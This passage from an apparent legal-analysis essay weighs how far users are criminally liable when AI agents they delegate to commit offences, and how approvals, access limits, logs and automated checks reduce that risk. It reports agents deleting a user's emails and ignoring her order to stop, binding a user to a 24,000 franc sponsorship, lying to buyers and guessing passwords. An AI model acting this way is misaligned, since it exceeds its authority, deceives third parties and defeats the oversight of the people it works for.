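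An agent may not follow the instructions it is given. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A user who has seen an agent do this can still cite the instruction as proof of what they wanted, but not as proof that they thought the risk was small.

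Restricting access is more reliable because it works even if the agent disobeys or the user isn't watching. The traveler looking for a cheap flight to Lisbon could give the agent a browser with no saved passwords and a prepaid card with €150 on it. The agent could still guess a password, but it could not use the traveler's work login or empty a bank account.

The restriction has to limit the means by which the agent could cause the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. A low limit on his card would not have prevented this, because the agent only needed to send messages to make the promise. Similarly, a phone-selling agent has to write to buyers to do its job, and that is all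 it needs to be able to lie to them.

### What approval does to the odds

The user can also make the agent stop and ask before it takes a risky step. Suppose, as before, that the user gives the agent 520 tasks a year, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of a criminal act. If the user's approval step catches nine in ten of those acts, the risk per task falls to 1 in 20,000, and the chance of at least one criminal act during the year is

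1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^520 ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6%, down from about 23%. Even over the whole year, that is below the 5% that Simons uses to illustrate a fixed threshold for a substantial risk. The approval step also helps to show that the user did not grossly depart from how a law-abiding person would behave.

All of this depends on the user catching nine in ten harmful actions, and people who approve actions all day catch far fewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is about its agent for programmers, calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.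 The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with the experiment, although most of those requests are probably harmless.

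People outside the software industry did better in Yan's study, though not well. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

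If approval catches criminal acts at the rates in these two studies, the yearly chance for the user with 520 tasks would be as follows.

| Who or what checks | Share caught | Chance of a criminal act in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 23% |
| Paid testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 22% |
| Paid testers overall | 13.6% | 20% |
| Non-specialists approving every action | 59.6% | 10% |
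| Automated check | 89% | 2.8% |
| The assumed careful user | 90% | 2.6% |

These rates are only a rough guide, because dangerous commands and unwanted lounge passes are different from crimes. Still, if users approve actions without reading them, an approval step provides almost none of the protection estimated in the first calculation.

### Approving without understanding

Some users give up on approvals altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do.

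A user can approve an obscure request without knowing what it does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. "Send the attached price list to Priya" looks innocent unless the user knows that the agent took the list from a rival's private site. The furniture maker who clicked "yes" to using a dealer's password was in a different position, because that request described the intrusion.

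Even users who work hard at checking can miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI coding agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some than on others. A user who honestly believes the work is fine is not reckless, however poor the check was. Whether the user was negligent depends on what a reasonable person would have tested.

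Users who know that they are not really checking are in a worse position. If the records show 200 approvals, each one second after the last, the user can't claim to have relied on the approval step to keep the risk low. But a prosecutor shouldn't treat the approvals as enthusiasm for what the agent did. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

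The best remedy is probably to ask the user for fewer, more important approvals. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A phone seller could let the agent arrange postage and answer questions about color by itself, and require approval only for messages that mention a phone's condition. A "never" rule is safer than a request for approval when the user would never want the action. Participants in Yan's study chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules.

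### Once the agent is running

Reading a sample of an agent's logs is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones. If an agent lies in one message in 20, a seller who reads 30 messages at random has about a 79% chance of seeing at least one lie. If an agent breaks into a computer in one task in 2,000, a user who reads the logs of 30 tasks has about a 1.5% chance of finding out. For such rare and serious acts, the user needs restrictions on access or an automatic alert.

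Reading a sample of the agent's output helps rebut an allegation of willful blindness, since it shows the user was trying to find out what the agent was doing. It also gives a seller in England evidence of due diligence if charged with a consumer protection offence. It doesn't protect a seller who finds a lie and leaves the agent running.

After a warning, a user should change what the agent can do, not just its instructions. If the agent has guessed a hotel's password, the user could block it from login pages until they understand why it did so. The change should also address the type of harm the user was warned about. If the agent made a false statement to a buyer, lowering its spending limit would not stop it from making another.

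Before starting the agent, a user should find out how to cut off its access, for instance by changing the marketplace password and canceling the payment card. If the user has a duty to act, cutting off access promptly will usually satisfy it, unless harm is still under way that the user could prevent.

Repair matters most when a sale is not yet complete. A seller who discovers the lie about the batteries could stop the agent and write to every buyer who has not paid to correct it. Those buyers would know the truth before paying, so a prosecutor could not say that the seller had taken their money dishonestly. For buyers who have already paid, a refund does not undo an offense, but it is evidence that the seller never wanted the deception, and it may reduce the sentence after a conviction.

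### A consumer, a small business and a bank

On the same assumptions, a consumer who gives an agent one task a week with no approval step runs a yearly risk of about 2.6%, the same as a small business that gives its agent ten tasks a week and catches nine criminal acts in ten. A jury might expect the consumer to leave the product's safeguards switched on, keep the agent away from passwords it didn't need, and respond if it misbehaved, but would not expect them to read logs every evening.

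Consumers also have little choice about how to supervise. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, found that users' only alternative to approving actions themselves was often an automated reviewer they had little or no control over. Someone who picks the automated reviewer because nothing else is practical has not obviously acted unreasonably.

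The small business should do more, because its customers rely on what it says and it repeats the same kinds of task. Even without a compliance department, a furniture maker could write standing instructions, give the agent its own account with limited access, and spend half an hour a week reading a sample of the agent's messages.

A bank that gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year can't make the yearly chance of a criminal act small. Even if it catches nine in ten such acts, it should expect to miss about five a year, and the chance of missing at least one is over 99%. It has to argue in its defense that the remaining risk was justified because it had taken every precaution worth its cost. This standard is demanding for a bank, which can pay people to test agents before use and to investigate each failure. A jury considering negligence would also expect more of a bank's risk manager, who is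 paid to notice such risks.

The bank's size doesn't make any one manager guilty. The manager who received last month's report of forged customer signatures is much more likely to be guilty than the one who only approved the software budget.

### Relying on the developer

Users of AI agents may reasonably rely on much that they can't inspect, provided the reliance is genuine, just as drivers rely on brakes they could not build or test.

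Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing cases that did not exist. Pearson quotes his explanation that he "just never could imagine that ChatGPT would fabricate cases". The court in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was considering professional sanctions, not a crime, but the explanation shows how far relying on an AI can excuse a user. If it was true, he was not reckless in the criminal-law sense when he filed the brief. It would not have been a defence to negligence, because a reasonable lawyer looks up the cases. He also could no longer rely on it once somebody questioned the citations. Yao notes that the lawyers kept defending the cases after that, and that the court held this against them.

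Relying on a developer's safeguard can be more careful than checking by hand. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed, while the check blocked 800 that the humans had approved. A programmer who leaves the check on and reads none of the commands may therefore take less risk than a colleague who turns it off and clicks through every request.

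But the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so its results are little evidence of whether it would stop a lie to a buyer. Anthropic also states that the check "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). A user who read that advice and let the agent reorganize a hospital's live database overnight could not claim that the developer had told them it was safe.

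The most ambitious safeguard would be an agent that refuses to commit crimes. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to obey core laws even when the people they serve tell them not to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that suits the person they work for. They compare a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught.

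If reliable law-following agents existed, choosing one would be good evidence that a user was neither reckless nor negligent. It would also make intent less plausible, because a fraudster has little reason to choose an agent that refuses to commit fraud. It would not clear a user who tricked the agent, for instance by telling it that the worn batteries were new. If such agents became common and cheap, choosing one advertised as never refusing anything would begin to look suspicious.

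O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that agents follow the law by default, and they would allow even law-following agents to take some legal risks. An agent might also break the law because it did not find the fact that made its action illegal. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that the agents refused a harmful action when told of the harm, but often carried it out when the evidence was only on the screen. When the decisive fact was in an email that the task did not require them to read, they hardly ever opened it, and they carried out the harmful action in more than 90% of runs.

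A user can reduce this problem by giving the agent the important facts directly. The phone seller's stock list recorded that the batteries were worn, but an agent trying to sell quickly might never check that column. The seller needs only a few seconds to type "All the batteries are worn, so never describe one as new."

### What official standards would prove

On September 9, 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organizations that run AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the standards would cover keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, monitoring them in real time, and revoking their access at any moment. Axios' *New bill cracks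 down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* also lists tamper-proof logs.

The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards, so they are unlikely to exist before the end of 2027. The bill would not make it a crime for a user to ignore them.

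In court, following such a standard would be evidence of reasonable care, and would make it harder to call the user's conduct a gross deviation from what law-abiding people do. But it would not be a complete defense, because a company could keep a perfect inventory of its agents while a sales manager read the false claims they sent to customers and did nothing. The proposed standards are mainly about network security, so they would be more useful to a company whose agent broke into a supplier's system than to one whose agent misdescribed phones.

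Ignoring the standard would have a similarly limited effect. It could help prove that a business was negligent if the business should have known about the standard. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would also have to show that someone was aware of the risk the standard was meant to reduce. A pensioner selling a sofa would have a good defense to both allegations, since nobody expects private sellers to follow federal guidance for network administrators.

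Rinaldini expects something similar in Italy, where courts may use the duties in the AI Act to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. She advises companies that use high-risk systems to define responsibilities and document their checks, because they may have to show that their controls operated in practice. A written policy requiring daily monitoring is damaging evidence if the monitoring never happened.

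### The cost of watching

A common objection is that close supervision defeats the purpose of delegating, since a user who has to read every message might as well write them.

The objection holds if the user supervises every step. Suppose again that the agent's 520 tasks save the user 260 hours a year. If each task has 20 steps and the user spends a minute checking each one, supervision takes about 173 hours, or two-thirds of the time saved. If the user checks only one risky step per task for two minutes, supervision takes about 17 hours and the user still saves 243 hours.

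The fault tests do not require a user to check every step, because a user can often justify leaving 19 harmless steps unchecked. The objection that supervision is too burdensome is stronger when almost every step is risky, as when an agent negotiates with frightened tenants about eviction. A user who finds that work too burdensome to check should narrow the task or give it to a person, because the burden is a poor excuse for exposing someone else to a serious risk.

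### Logs as evidence against the user

The other objection is that logs help the prosecutor. A cautious lawyer might advise a user to keep as few records as possible, because without a log the user can honestly deny knowing about a lie they would otherwise have read about.

That advice is risky even for a user who cares only about avoiding conviction. Turning off a log after becoming suspicious can itself amount to willful blindness. The buyers will still have the false messages, and the marketplace and the developer may have their own records, so deleting the user's copy may remove only the evidence that helps the user, such as the instruction to be honest or the limits on the agent's access. Yao, writing about civil liability, treats the log of exchanges between user and agent as the main evidence of where the agent departed from what the user authorized, and an innocent user needs that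 evidence at least as much in a criminal trial.

Someone who finds a problem in the agent's log and lets the agent continue is in a worse position than someone who never looked. A seller who plans to read 30 messages a week should therefore decide beforehand what would make them stop the agent. One false statement about a battery should be enough, at least until the seller finds out how many other buyers received the same message.
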